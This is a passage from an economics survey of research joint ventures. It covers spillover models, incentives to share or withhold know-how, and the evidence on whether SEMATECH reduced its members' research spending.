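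Hinloopen shows that firms with joint budgets always earn more when they share more of their results, and that society gains too. In the example, each firm's profit rises from 1,323 to 2,000. Firms with separate budgets have a weaker reason to share. If there are many of them and much of their research already leaks, sharing everything lowers their profits.

The members would earn even more if they also set prices together. In the example, they would each do 50 units of research, cut their unit cost to zero, charge 100 instead of 80 and earn 2,500 each. Customers would still pay less than under full competition, but only because research in this example is so cheap. If γ is 8 instead of 2, the price is 129.1 under full competition, 125.0 under joint research with full sharing, and 142.9 under collusion on both research and prices. In Hinloopen's simulations, society usually does better under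 full competition than under collusion on both. The case for joint budgets therefore depends on the firms continuing to compete for customers.

### One laboratory or two

The last line of the table overstates the saving from sharing results. Each firm spends 1,600 and finds a way to save 40, so sharing the results saves each firm 80. If one laboratory had the whole 3,200, it would save each firm only 56.6. Dividing the money between two laboratories produces 41 per cent more only because the formula adds their results together as if they never overlapped. In practice, two laboratories working on the same problem would often make the same discoveries, because each starts with the cheapest ones.

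Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, argued on these grounds that d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is "of questionable validity" when spillovers are large. An earlier version, Amir (1998), called it invalid in that case. Later work by Amir, in *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, proposed testing any such model by whether a given sum always lowers costs more when spent in one laboratory than when split between two whose results leak to each other. With the research costs assumed here, the model passes only when β is below about 0.41, so it fails wherever joint budgets would increase research.

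Kamien and colleagues avoided the problem by adding up the firms' spending instead of their results. If y is a firm's spending, the equivalent formula for the example is

cut in firm 1's unit cost = √(y₁ + βy₂)

A firm working alone gets as much for its money as before, but two laboratories that share everything now do exactly as well as one laboratory with their combined budget.

| Arrangement | Cost cut if results add | Spending per firm | Cost cut if spending adds | Spending per firm |
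|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full competition | 31.6 | 693 | 25.0 | 521 |
| Joint budgets only | 19.0 | 252 | 15.4 | 197 |
| Result-sharing only | 28.6 | 204 | 12.5 | 78 |
| Both | 80.0 | 1,600 | 28.6 | 408 |

Doing both is still the best arrangement, but it now lowers costs by only 3.6 more than full competition does, down from 48.4. The firms also spend 22 per cent less than they would as full competitors. A fall in members' spending, which economists have looked for at SEMATECH, therefore does not by itself show that useful research has fallen.

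When spending adds up, rather than results, sharing results alone halves the cost reduction and becomes the worst of the four arrangements. It also lowers the combined benefit to firms and customers from 5,903 to 5,469. When results add up, sharing alone raises that benefit from 6,310 to 6,939, because the savings on research outweigh the higher price.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Hinloopen doubted that the objection fundamentally changes the results. Lambertini and Rossini (2004), in *The gains from cooperative R&D with a concave technology and spillovers*, cite Amir for the view that the two models are the same after a change of units. But Amir argues that the research processes can be made equivalent while some of the main conclusions still differ. The example supports Hinloopen on the threshold, which is one half under both formulas, and Amir on almost everything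 else.

Lambertini and Rossini's own model also supports the threshold. They assumed that research brings costs ever closer to zero without reaching it, which rules out some of the extreme outcomes of the earlier model. Joint budgets alone again benefited customers and society only when β was above one half. A single laboratory whose cost the firms split was better than either separate research or joint budgets alone at every β below 1.

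The original formula, which adds up the firms' results, suits a venture that divides a problem into separate parts. If one firm works on an engine and the other on a gearbox, their savings add up, and neither repeats the other's early discoveries. The formula poorly describes a venture in which every member does the same kind of work and they share results afterwards.

### Closer rivals and more of them

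The threshold of one half applies when products are identical and firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Hinloopen let the products differ, using a number θ that runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. When firms choose quantities, joint budgets increase research if the spillover β is above θ/2. If θ is 0.5, the spillover only has to exceed 0.25, because each firm's research takes fewer sales from the other.

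When two firms compete by setting prices, the threshold is θ/(2 − θ²). It is 0.29 when θ is 0.5 and 0.76 when θ is 0.9, and it approaches 1 as the products become identical. Firms that compete on price pass more of any cost saving on to customers, so they have more to gain by agreeing not to start a round of cost-cutting. Price-competing makers of nearly identical goods would therefore use a joint budget to reduce research at almost any level of leakage.

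Adding firms does not change the threshold when firms choose quantities, but it raises the threshold when they set prices. The number of firms has a much larger effect on result-sharing. The next table extends the example to more firms, using the version in which spending adds up, and shows how far unit costs fall.

| Number of firms | Full competition | Result-sharing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
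| 2 | 25.0 | 12.5 | 28.6 |
| 4 | 15.7 | 4.2 | 19.0 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 0.8 | 9.0 |

With ten firms, sharing results without setting budgets together removes almost nine tenths of the cost reduction. Each firm does very little research because it would have to pay the full cost and then give the results to nine competitors. If the ten also set budgets together, they lower costs by more than they would if they competed fully, and spend less than half as much in total. A joint budget is therefore far more important in an industry-wide agreement than in one between two firms.

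Kamien and Zang found that customers sometimes pay less if the industry splits into competing ventures instead of forming a single one, and that in those cases exactly two ventures are best. In the example, suppose that the four firms form two pairs, each of which shares results and sets a joint budget, while a fifth of each pair's spending still leaks to the other. Unit costs then fall by 26.3, compared with 19.0 in a single venture, and the price is 99.0 instead of 104.8. Costs fall further because each pair can still gain an advantage over the other, whereas no member of a single venture can use its research to win sales from the other members.

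The firms would not choose to split into two pairs, because each would earn 350, compared with 476 in a single venture and 381 with no venture. If an authority wanted two ventures, it would probably have to limit their membership.

### Unequal members

All of these calculations assume that the firms do equal amounts of research, but identical firms do not always behave alike. *One-Way Spillovers, Endogenous Innovator/Imitator Roles and Research Joint Ventures* (Amir and Wooders, 1997) considers knowledge that flows in only one direction, where firms become innovators or imitators through their own choices. Amir and Wooders also showed that equal research by separate firms can be unstable. A firm that gets slightly ahead sells more, so a further cut in unit cost is worth more to it, while its rival sells less and has less reason to continue. If research is cheap enough, the gap keeps growing.

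A joint venture might want its members to have unequal research budgets. If one member does most of the research and little of it leaks, that member has lower costs and makes more of the output, which can raise total profit. Salant and Shaffer therefore argued that economists were wrong to assume equal budgets. Leahy and Neary (2005), in *Symmetric research joint ventures*, replied that unequal budgets are best only when research is cheap, because spreading the work saves money when costs rise steeply with effort.

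Their formulas show that the exception is narrow. In the two-firm example with β at 0.2, equal budgets maximise joint profit when γ is above 1.28. When γ is below 0.96, equal research by separate firms is unstable, so there is no ordinary competitive outcome to compare the venture with. The objection therefore affects the comparison only if γ is between 0.96 and 1.28, and this range shrinks to nothing as the number of firms grows. It also disappears when members share all their results, since everyone then has the same costs no matter who did the research. Even within the range, the member that did less research would want compensation for its lost sales, and the others might be unable or unwilling to pay it.

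Unequal leakage is a more serious difficulty. A firm that keeps its own findings secret but learns a lot from its rival already has most of what a joint venture could offer. Atallah (2005), in *Research Joint Ventures Cartelization with Asymmetric R&D Spillovers*, found that such a firm may prefer full competition. In this model, firms share results and set joint budgets when leakage is only slightly unequal, compete fully when it is moderately unequal, and set joint budgets without sharing results when it is very unequal.

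The comparison between separate and joint research does not depend on straight-line demand or on firms ending up the same size. Amir, Evstigneev and Wooders (2003), in *Noncooperative versus cooperative R&D with endogenous spillover rates*, extended the earlier results without either assumption. The threshold of one half is less general because it changes with how similar the products are and how the firms compete. More generally, joint budgets increase research only if enough of it benefits rivals. The warning against sharing results without setting budgets together is the most useful conclusion in practice, and it becomes stronger under the more realistic formula and with more firms. The large gain from doing both is the least reliable conclusion because it comes mostly from adding up results that would overlap.

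### Research that always works

In all of these models, a firm that pays for research is certain to lower its costs, and its rival free-rides on that cost reduction. In the bandit model, a firm instead free-rides on the news of whether the research works.

In a model where firms free-ride on the benefits of each other's research, they do too little research but do not delay it. They choose their budgets once, at the same time, so they have nothing to learn by waiting. Such a model cannot explain why oil companies rushed to drill just before their leases ran out.

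A fall in spending also means different things under the two kinds of free-riding. When research always works, firms that spend less end up with higher costs than they could have had. When research can fail, firms may spend less because one firm's failure has saved the others from repeating it. To tell a loss from a saving, an observer would need to know which projects the firms dropped and why, as well as how much they spent.

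Much real research has features of both models. A trial of a new drug may fail, which would be useful news to other companies, or it may succeed, and the drug would then take patients from theirs. If the companies set their budgets together, the useful news would be a reason to fund the trial and the lost sales would be a reason not to. Neither model can show which effect is stronger, because d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's has no uncertainty and the bandit model has no rivalry.

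## What members keep from one another

The founders of MCC, the American computer consortium, were reluctant at first to send it their best researchers, perhaps because they feared giving away more expertise than they would receive (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, 1991, *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures*). A contract can oblige a company to send ten engineers, but outsiders can't easily tell whether they are its best. The models of shared research budgets nonetheless assume that members who agree to share their results will share all of them.

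Even members who could see everything might not choose to share everything. Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, modelled a venture whose members decide together how much to share, knowing that some of it will leak to outsiders. If sharing costs nothing, they share everything when the leaks are small and nothing when the leaks are large. They are more likely to share if the venture includes most of the industry, because fewer outsiders can benefit. Real ventures often share only some of their information, which Atallah attributes to the cost of sharing and to incompatible technologies. Another explanation is that each member decides for itself what to share.

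### Selling knowledge the buyer has not seen

A company with a useful method cannot easily prove what it is worth without explaining it, and a rival that has heard the explanation no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. It is one reason oil companies in the North Sea did not sell one another their well results.

One way round the problem is to agree on the price first and collect it later. d’Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (2000), in *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge*, examined a contract of this kind between two laboratories racing for the same patent. The leader knows more than its rival and can pass on some or all of its knowledge. The rival pays a licence fee only if it wins the patent. Before any fee, each laboratory can expect to gain

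value of the patent × own success rate / (own rate + other's rate + discount rate)

Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, the leader's success rate is 0.2 a year, the rival's is 0.1 and the discount rate is 0.05. If the leader shares everything, the rival's rate rises to 0.2. If it shares half of its advantage, the rival's rate rises to 0.15. The table shows each firm's expected payoff in millions of dollars.

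| Agreement | Leader | Rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 57.1 | 28.6 | 85.7 |
| Leader shares everything for free | 44.4 | 44.4 | 88.9 |
| Leader shares everything, rival pays 32 if it wins | 58.7 | 30.2 | 88.9 |
| Leader shares half, rival pays 32 if it wins | 62.0 | 25.5 | 87.5 |

Sharing raises the total because one of the laboratories will probably succeed sooner, but the leader loses 12.7 if it shares for free. Any fee between about 29 and 36 makes both better off, provided the leader actually shares everything.

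The last line shows that with a fixed fee, the leader gains by holding back half of its knowledge, and the rival does worse than with no agreement. A rival that expected this would refuse to sign. D'Aspremont and colleagues therefore make the fee rise with the amount of knowledge shared. If the two laboratories divide the gain equally, the rival owes 32.1 for everything and 19.4 for half. The leader then earns 58.7 by sharing everything and 57.3 by sharing half.

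The rival can offer these terms without knowing how much the leader knows, because the leader cannot hand over knowledge it does not have. In this model, whichever laboratory makes the offers can take the whole gain from sharing.

The best-informed firms may stay out of a joint venture, leaving it to those with the least to teach. In *To Reveal or Not to Reveal*, Rosenkranz (2001) studied firms that show their willingness to cooperate by revealing part of what they know before they bid against each other for a contract. Refusing to cooperate is always an equilibrium, but when spillovers are moderate there is another in which only firms with little know-how cooperate. Atallah notes that technology leaders in Japan were more reluctant than others to join some consortia, and Hitachi's refusal to join the laser project fits that pattern.

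### What the others cannot check

A fee that rises with the amount shared is useful only if a court can work out how much the leader told its rival after the rival has won its patent. Perez-Castrillo and Sandonis (1997), in *Disclosure of know-how in research joint ventures*, studied ventures in which shared know-how lowers the expected cost of a project. As Atallah summarises the results, a venture may never form because its members cannot easily write a contract covering the transfer. Penalties for withholding can help, but the other members need much the same evidence to impose a penalty as they would to set the fee.

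Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for rules that require less evidence. In their model, each member reveals as much as it likes and then does its own research towards the same innovation. An impartial overseer names the member that revealed the most as leader, without having to measure how much less the others revealed. If one other member succeeds, it pays the leader a share of its profit equal to each member's chance of success. If several others succeed, one of them, chosen at random, uses the innovation and pays the leader its full value. In both cases the leader stays out of the market, because price competition would destroy the profit that funds its fee.

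With two members, a small increase in the rival's chance of success, p, affects the leader in two ways. It costs the leader P times the increase, where P is the leader's own chance, because the leader is less likely to succeed alone. But it brings in 2p times the increase in fees, because the rival pays more often and pays a larger share. With N members, the comparison is between P and Np, so the leader gains by revealing a little more when

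number of members × others' chance of success > leader's own chance of success

The leader's chance of success cannot be more than 1, so members of a group of N firms will reveal everything if even a firm with the least possible knowledge would succeed with probability at least 1/N. This threshold is one in two for two firms and one in ten for ten.

This condition fails when superior knowledge is rare and valuable. If there are only two members and the rival has almost no chance of succeeding without help, the leader earns hardly any fees from the first few facts it reveals, so it prefers to keep its advantage. The rules can also produce too much sharing, because the leader earns the most when several other members succeed, even though a second success adds nothing for customers.

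An entry fee corrects both faults. The other members pay the leader before they begin their research, whether or not they later succeed, and the leader decides how many of them may take part. In the model, members then always reveal everything, and the number doing research is the best one for society. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that competition authorities might object to one firm charging its rivals for permission to do research, or shutting them out.

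Both versions assume that members can check at no cost whatever a firm reveals, and that the leader knows everything the others know and more. The second assumption does not hold in many real partnerships. If one firm understands lenses and the other understands film, neither knows everything the other knows. Such firms may be more willing to share what they know because each learns something in return, but a fair price is harder to set.

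A member could also try to start the exchange by promising to disclose its own know-how whatever the others do. Sandonis (2003), in *Unilateral commitments to disclose know-how in research joint ventures*, found that this brings about cooperation only when the partners' technologies complement each other, the innovation is neither very valuable nor nearly worthless, and the partners are not too good at absorbing what they are told.

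### Learning and leaving

A member that learns quickly may not stay. Suppose membership costs a firm 5 a year, and the other members' knowledge is worth 12 to it in the first year but only 3 in the second, when most of it is no longer new. The firm will leave after the first year. If the others expect this, they will hold back their best material until the second year, and the first year will be worth less than 12.

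Joint ventures tend to be short-lived. Atallah cites a 1989 study by Kogut that found them highly unstable, often because the business failed or the partners could not agree on how to run it, so desertion explains only some of the instability. Precompetitive research may be especially prone to desertion. Atallah also cites work noting that its results are general and abstract, which makes it easy for a member to leave. A departing engineer can use a general principle anywhere, unlike a specialised machine, which is useful mainly in the plant that holds it.

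Free-riding on other firms' research has limits, and one reason is that a firm's ability to use outside knowledge, which Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity, depends on its own research. Suppose other members' results would be worth 40 to a firm that could use them all. The firm can use half of them if it keeps a research team costing 10, but only a tenth if it doesn't. Cutting the team would save 10 and lose 16, so the team pays for itself even if it never discovers anything. Firms seem to behave this way. A study of American industrial laboratories cited by Atallah found that they spent more on learning when there was more outside knowledge to learn from.

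A firm that wants to understand its rivals' results must do some research of its own, which weakens the earlier warning that firms sharing results without a joint budget will cut their own research. But it may need to do far less than the group would like. The need for absorptive capacity, the ability to learn from others' research, also does not protect a firm from a strong competitor that can understand its methods at once and use them in the same market. That may be why Sandonis found that a one-sided promise to share works only when partners are not too good at learning.

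Companies can limit what a capable partner learns by working with it on fewer things. Oxley and Sampson (2004) found that direct competitors narrow the scope of their alliances. Atallah cites research showing that Japanese firms shared less when a device was close to sale or when competition between them was strong. The chip makers in SEMATECH retreated from joint work on manufacturing processes. A narrow agreement is easier to keep, but close competitors are the firms most likely to be running the same experiments, so the subjects they leave out may be the ones on which they duplicate the most work.

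### Letting a rival repeat a failure

A firm may hide a method that works to protect its lead, or hide one that has failed so that its rival keeps wasting time on it. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, working paper 2013, journal version 2016) begins with two examples from mathematics. Andrew Wiles worked on Fermat's Last Theorem in secret for eight years, publishing an old paper every six months so that nobody would guess what he was doing. In the Polymath Project, 27 mathematicians worked on a problem in public, posted more than 800 comments, including wrong turns, and solved a more general version in 37 days. The problems were very different, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much time openness saves, but it does show that a prize can make people less willing to admit mistakes.

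In Akcigit and Liu's model, two firms start on a risky line of research that leads either to a valuable product or to a dead end. They can find out which only by working on it, and how long that takes depends on luck. A second, safe line is certain to lead eventually to a less valuable product. The first firm to find a product takes the whole reward. Everyone sees a success, because the winner patents it, but only the firm that reaches a dead end knows about it. Neither firm can see which line the other is working on.

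A firm that reaches the dead end switches to the safe line. If it tells its rival, the rival switches too, and they race for the smaller prize. If it keeps quiet, it has the safe line to itself until the rival reaches the same dead end. In a numerical example based on drug industry figures, the safe product is worth $87 million and would cost a firm working alone $63 million on average to find. The paper's formulas then imply that the slower firm can expect $6.6 million if it reports the dead end and $11.1 million if it keeps quiet.

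Hiding a failure wastes effort directly, because the other firm keeps working on something that cannot succeed. In the example, this lasts an average of 9.6 months when the slower firm is repeating the failure and 11.4 months when the faster firm is.

It also makes the slower firm give up too soon. Unlike a firm in the bandit model, this firm learns nothing from its own lack of results, because good and bad lines take equally long to reveal themselves. It loses hope because of its rival's silence, which may mean that the rival has reached a dead end and moved on. If the rival has announced nothing after t months, the firm's belief that the line is good has fallen to

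starting belief / [1 + (1 − starting belief) × rival's monthly discovery rate × t]

In the example, the starting belief that the risky line is good is one in six, and the faster firm's discovery rate is 6.5 per cent a month. After 36 months of silence, the slower firm's belief is below 6 per cent, and the expected prize on the risky line has fallen from $233 million to $79 million, a little less than the safe product is worth. The slower firm therefore switches to the safe product, even if the risky line is good and its rival is still working on it. If the firms reported their dead ends, silence would not make the slower firm more pessimistic, and both would continue.

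Together these effects raise the work needed for each successful risky drug from 11 firm-years to 14.9, and the average spending from $382 million to $499 million. Akcigit and Liu put the total loss at 12 to 13 per cent of what the firms could achieve by sharing everything. Nearly all of this loss comes from repeated dead ends. Giving up early costs the firms less than $0.4 million but delays discovery on the risky line by almost four years. The calculation does not include the effect of this delay on patients.

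These figures come from a model fitted to a few industry averages and are not estimates of what drug companies have actually lost. The model's logic is more persuasive than its percentages. Surprisingly, the loss is still $19.3 million, or 12 per cent, even if the safe product is worth only $1 more than it costs to find, because a firm loses nothing by hiding a dead end and will therefore do so for any gain.

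A small payment could persuade a firm to disclose a dead end. Akcigit and Liu describe a mediator to whom two competing firms can report failures. The first firm to prove that it has reached a dead end receives a payment from the other, and both then switch to the safe line of research. The payment must be large enough that a firm prefers reporting at once to reporting later or leaving without disclosing the failure, but small enough that the firm likely to pay it is still willing to take part.

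If the safe product is worth $10 million more than it costs, the smallest payments that work are $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one. These payments recover $22 million. The slower firm needs more because its report brings a stronger competitor onto the safe line. If the margin is only $1, payments of 50 cents and 20 cents are enough.

If companies could avoid a $19 million loss for less than a dollar, they would presumably be doing so already, so the real obstacles must lie outside the model. Akcigit and Liu do not present the mechanism as practical, and they assume that a firm can prove its failure by showing its data. But a mediator looking at the data from Pfizer's CETP trial would still have had to decide whether the whole approach had failed or only Pfizer's compound.

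The proposal does have one advantage over a law that forces companies to publish their failures. Under the proposal, a firm that waits for a competitor's bad news has to pay the firm that ran the trial.

### What each remedy can do

Firms have tried or considered several ways to make sharing safer. The table compares six of them.

| Remedy | What it helps with | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
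| Neutral laboratory | All members can see the results of joint trials, including failures | Members choose what to bring and can run other trials at home |
| Seconded staff | Colleagues can judge a visitor's skill and learn things that nobody has written down | The employer chooses whom to send, and visitors take knowledge home |
| Ownership rules | A member that leaves cannot freely exploit the joint results | It keeps what its staff have learned, and needs no licence to avoid a known failure |
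| Entry fees | The best-informed member earns money by revealing what it knows | Someone must judge who revealed the most, and competition law may forbid the fee |
| Staged disclosure | A firm loses less if its partner cheats or leaves early | Progress is slow, and the last stage gives little reason to be honest |
| Computation on data that stay with their owners | Members can learn from one another's records without handing them over | Nobody else can easily check whether the records are complete |

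A neutral laboratory is the most direct remedy for members hiding failed lines of research, because no single member controls the negative results. In research that Atallah cites, joint facilities are associated with more sharing than separate laboratories are, yet cooperating Japanese firms usually kept separate laboratories. A joint laboratory also doesn't stop members from hiding work they do elsewhere. MCC's members kept their own research programmes, which the consortium did not restrict.

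Ownership rules can encourage members to explain their methods as well as discourage them from leaving. A well-known result in contract theory is that no more than one party should have a veto over an asset. Rosenkranz and Schmitz (1999), in *Know-How Disclosure and Incomplete Contracts*, found that research ventures can be an exception when partners decide how much know-how to disclose. If neither partner can use the joint result without the other's consent, a firm can share know-how without enabling its partner to carry on alone.

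Staged disclosure has the same weakness as taking turns to experiment. If both firms know which exchange will be the last, neither risks losing future exchanges by cheating in that one, and if they expect cheating then, they may not cooperate in the earlier exchanges either. An open-ended arrangement avoids this problem. So does a credible threat to pass a cheating partner's secrets to other firms, as long as the secrets are easy to explain and those firms can use them.

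Firms can run a joint calculation while each keeps its own data, as drug companies tried in a project called MELLODDY. This removes much of the risk in sharing records, but it is less useful for skills and hunches, which are not in the records. A member can also still leave out its failed experiments before the calculation begins, and the others would then get a slightly worse answer with no way of knowing why.

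## Semiconductor and Japanese consortia: less duplication or more research?

In 1987 fourteen American semiconductor companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing, and the US government agreed to pay about half of its costs. The companies had two possible reasons to work together. They might have been neglecting research that would help their rivals as much as themselves, and needed a consortium to commit them to doing it. Or they might have been duplicating each other's research, and could save money by doing it once and sharing the results. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, call these the commitment hypothesis and the sharing hypothesis. They studied members' research budgets, which should rise under the first hypothesis and fall under the second.

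Members paid dues of about 1 per cent of their chip sales. If the dues funded research that nobody would otherwise have done, and members kept spending as much on their own laboratories, their total research spending would rise by the amount of the dues, or about $100 million a year for the group. The case for public money would then be strong, because each firm would rather stay out and let the others pay.

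If the consortium replaced work that members were already doing, their spending would fall. Suppose the fourteen members are all the same size and the government matches their dues. The consortium then does research worth 28 per cent of one member's sales. If each dollar of it replaces u dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own laboratory by 28u per cent of sales and still know as much as before. After it has paid its dues, its total research spending has fallen by

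28u − 1 per cent of sales

Joining therefore saves money if u is above 1/28, or about 4 cents on the dollar. Irwin and Klenow argue that sharing gives the government no reason to contribute, since firms should be glad to save money without being paid to. Both hypotheses can be partly true, in which case the change in spending shows only which effect is larger.

### How SEMATECH worked

Annual dues ranged from $1 million to $15 million, so a firm with sales of $20 million would have paid 5 per cent of its sales, and a firm with sales of $3 billion only 0.5 per cent. Executives at smaller companies, such as Cypress Semiconductor, said that they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. About 220 of the 400 technical staff at the consortium's site in Austin, Texas, were on loan from members for six to thirty months. Several members' executives told government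 auditors that technology spread most easily through this kind of personal contact.

The Defense Department, which had worried about depending on foreign chips, paid the federal share. SEMATECH could not sell chips, and its members could do whatever research they liked in their own labs. It admitted only American-owned firms, and in 1988 it turned away the American operation of a Japanese company. Irwin and Klenow say the company was Hitachi, but Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, say it was NEC.

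The founders also tried to stop outsiders from free-riding. An equipment maker that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license the consortium's knowledge for the first two years. Non-members and equipment makers objected strongly. SEMATECH suspended the equipment rule in late 1991 and later dropped the licensing rule. Members kept the right to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else.

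### From shared processes to better machines

According to *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996), SEMATECH's first mission was to run a pilot factory where members could improve their manufacturing processes. One early goal was to shrink the lines etched on a chip from 0.80 to 0.25 microns. SEMATECH bought equipment, experimented with it and shared what it learned with members.

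SEMATECH shifted its spending from its own production lines to projects with equipment makers. Its purchases of equipment for those lines fell from $119 million in 1989 to $45 million in 1990. Over roughly the same period, its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million a year to about $130 million, more than half of the 1991 budget. In 1992, after hiring a new chief executive and reorganising, SEMATECH adopted a new long-range plan.

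The most likely explanation is that chip makers compete on their manufacturing processes but mostly buy their machines from the same suppliers. A member that brought a good process to Austin would have given its rivals an advantage it had paid for. A more reliable machine helps every buyer, and buyers don't have to reveal how they will use it. The change also suited the government, which wanted stronger American suppliers.

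But some members had joined for the process work and were unhappy to lose it. In January 1992, LSI Logic and Micron announced that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had turned from developing advanced processes to giving cash to equipment companies. Irwin and Klenow suggest that the firms that left may have had less use for the joint research, and note that larger members reputedly had more say in choosing it. A firm whose own processes are behind also has more to gain from sharing, though it is unclear whether this applied to the three that left.

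SEMATECH became a different kind of consortium while economists were trying to measure its effects. A shared process saves members from repeating one another's experiments, whereas a grant to an equipment maker looks more like commitment, because the improved machine eventually reaches firms that paid nothing for it. Neither involved much long-range science. About 80 per cent of research funds went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

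Federal funding for SEMATECH ended in 1996 by mutual agreement, and the members carried on, paying more than before. SEMATECH had already begun to work with foreign companies on larger silicon wafers, and in 1998 it set up a subsidiary, International SEMATECH, for such projects. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* dates the merger of the two bodies to January 2000. By 2003 five of the thirteen members were foreign. In the mid-2010s the consortium became part of a state university in Albany, New York.

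### Members' research budgets

Irwin and Klenow collected accounts for 1970 to 1993 from 71 American companies whose main business was semiconductors. Only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members were among them, because others, such as IBM, AT&T and Hewlett-Packard, mainly sold other things. The six members' research spending averaged 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 and 11.4 per cent afterwards. Non-members' spending rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent.

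Part of the difference could have come from new firms with large research budgets entering the industry in the 1980s. Irwin and Klenow therefore compared each firm with its own past. They also allowed for the firm's age, its research spending in the previous year and any change that affected all firms in the same year. They concluded that membership had lowered research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales. The six companies had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so the reduction comes to about $300 million a year. That is 9 per cent of what all the firms in the sample would otherwise have spent.

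By the formula above, a fall of 1.4 per cent means that u was about 0.086, so each dollar of joint research replaced less than 9 cents of a member's own. But each dollar of dues gave a member the use of $28 of research, so it could cut its own research spending by $2.40. Without the government's half, it could still have cut $1.20. This calculation is rough because members differed in size, but it fits their decision to keep paying dues after the subsidy ended.

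Irwin and Klenow also asked all the members directly, but only five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had allowed them to spend less. None reported the increase that the commitment hypothesis predicts.

### What survived a second look

Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. In the main table, the headings for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets were swapped. A misplaced decimal point also made one estimated fall 1.04 percentage points instead of 0.01.

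They also objected to the comparison group. All six SEMATECH members made a broad range of chips. Of the other 65 companies, ten designed chips but did not make them, eleven made only simple devices such as single transistors, and twelve had no direct part in making semiconductors. Changes in research spending at such firms are a poor guide to what Intel or Texas Instruments would have spent without SEMATECH.

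The table shows how much the estimate depends on these choices. Each figure is the change in a member's research spending as a percentage of sales, with its standard error in brackets. The true value should usually lie within about two standard errors of the estimate. The weighted estimates give large firms more influence.

| Firms compared | All firms count equally | Weighted by assets |
|---|---|---|
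| Irwin and Klenow's 71 firms, as published | −1.04 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.45) |
| The same firms, re-estimated | −0.01 (0.56) | −1.53 (0.52) |
| Makers of a broad range of chips only | −0.21 (0.90) | −1.29 (1.14) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers | −0.68 (0.71) | −1.52 (0.55) |
| Broad and specialised chip makers, more firms, data to 1998 | −3.96 (5.04) | −2.25 (0.69) |

The weighted estimates all show a fall, and most are too large to be explained by chance. When all firms count equally, none of the re-estimated figures is clearly different from zero. The most suitable comparison, among broad chip makers only, has too few firms to support a conclusion. Flamm and Wang also tried a method based on year-to-year changes, which corrects a bias that can arise when last year's spending is used to explain this year's. It gave estimates close to zero for some groups of firms and a fall of about one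 point for others, all with large margins of error.

Irwin and Klenow's published estimates for 1980 to 1993 alone showed falls of 1.2 to 1.8 points with either weighting. A fall in members' spending still seems more likely than a rise. But even the re-estimated weighted figure for the original 71 firms is consistent with anything from about $100 million to $530 million a year, so the $300 million estimate is very uncertain.

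Another difficulty with measuring research as a share of sales is that the share also falls when sales rise. If a company spends 12 per cent of its sales on research and its sales then grow by 13 per cent, the share drops to 10.6 per cent even if research spending stays the same. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that their $300 million estimate assumes SEMATECH had no effect on sales. That assumption is awkward, since SEMATECH's purpose was to help members sell more chips. They got similar results for research as a share of assets, which helps somewhat, although growing companies also acquire assets.

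Flamm and Wang argue that even if spending did fall, this would not rule out the commitment hypothesis. In the spillover model, firms that set budgets together cut their research if too little of it leaks to rivals, so members could commit to a joint programme and still spend less.

Sharing costs does not always reduce spending, either. When a project is too expensive for any one firm, firms that split the cost spend money they would not have spent alone. Flamm and Wang add that sharing the cost of preliminary work can make it worthwhile for each firm to start further projects of its own. Irwin and Klenow point out that their formula leaves out this possibility because it treats joint research as a substitute for a member's own.

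Flamm and Wang also dispute the claim that a subsidy is pointless if firms are only sharing research. A company that invents something useful rarely captures all of the invention's value to customers, so it may do too little research even when nothing leaks to rivals. And if sharing makes the industry more profitable, new firms may enter and do their own research, so total research spending in the industry falls by less than spending by existing firms.

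Irwin and Klenow had argued that if members were paying for research they would rather leave to others, they would need both the subsidy and the rule that kept new equipment from outsiders. SEMATECH lost the rule in 1991 and the subsidy in 1996, but its members kept paying, presumably because they expected to gain from membership. This may be the best evidence for the sharing hypothesis, but it isn't conclusive, because members still received new machines first and the consortium had changed its projects and begun to admit foreign firms.

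### Whether the projects paid, and what revived the industry

Link and colleagues estimated the rate of return to SEMATECH's members from a sample of projects that it had finished by April 1993. This method avoids the problem of finding comparable non-members, but it relies on what the members reported. According to Flamm and Wang, the companies had never kept consistent records of what they gained. If a company would not quantify a benefit, Link and colleagues counted it as zero, and they noted that their rates of return were therefore probably too low.

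The rates might also be too high, because the companies that gave figures were estimating the value of something they had chosen to buy, and a sample of finished projects leaves out any that SEMATECH abandoned. Intel, for example, believed that better yields and production had saved it $200 million to $300 million, in return for about $17 million a year, but it could not observe what its yields would have been without SEMATECH.

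A high return is also consistent with either commitment or sharing. If a project costs a member $1 million and is worth $3 million to it, the $3 million may be the value of a result the member would not otherwise have had (commitment), or money it would have spent on the same work in its own laboratory (sharing).

Share prices are harder to influence than survey answers. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices moved when SEMATECH announced technical results. Members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, gained noticeably, while companies that mainly sold chips gained little. There was some evidence that non-members gained too. These results are a problem for the spending studies, which left out the chip-using members that investors thought gained the most. Those studies also compared members with non-members,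 even though SEMATECH may have affected the non-members.

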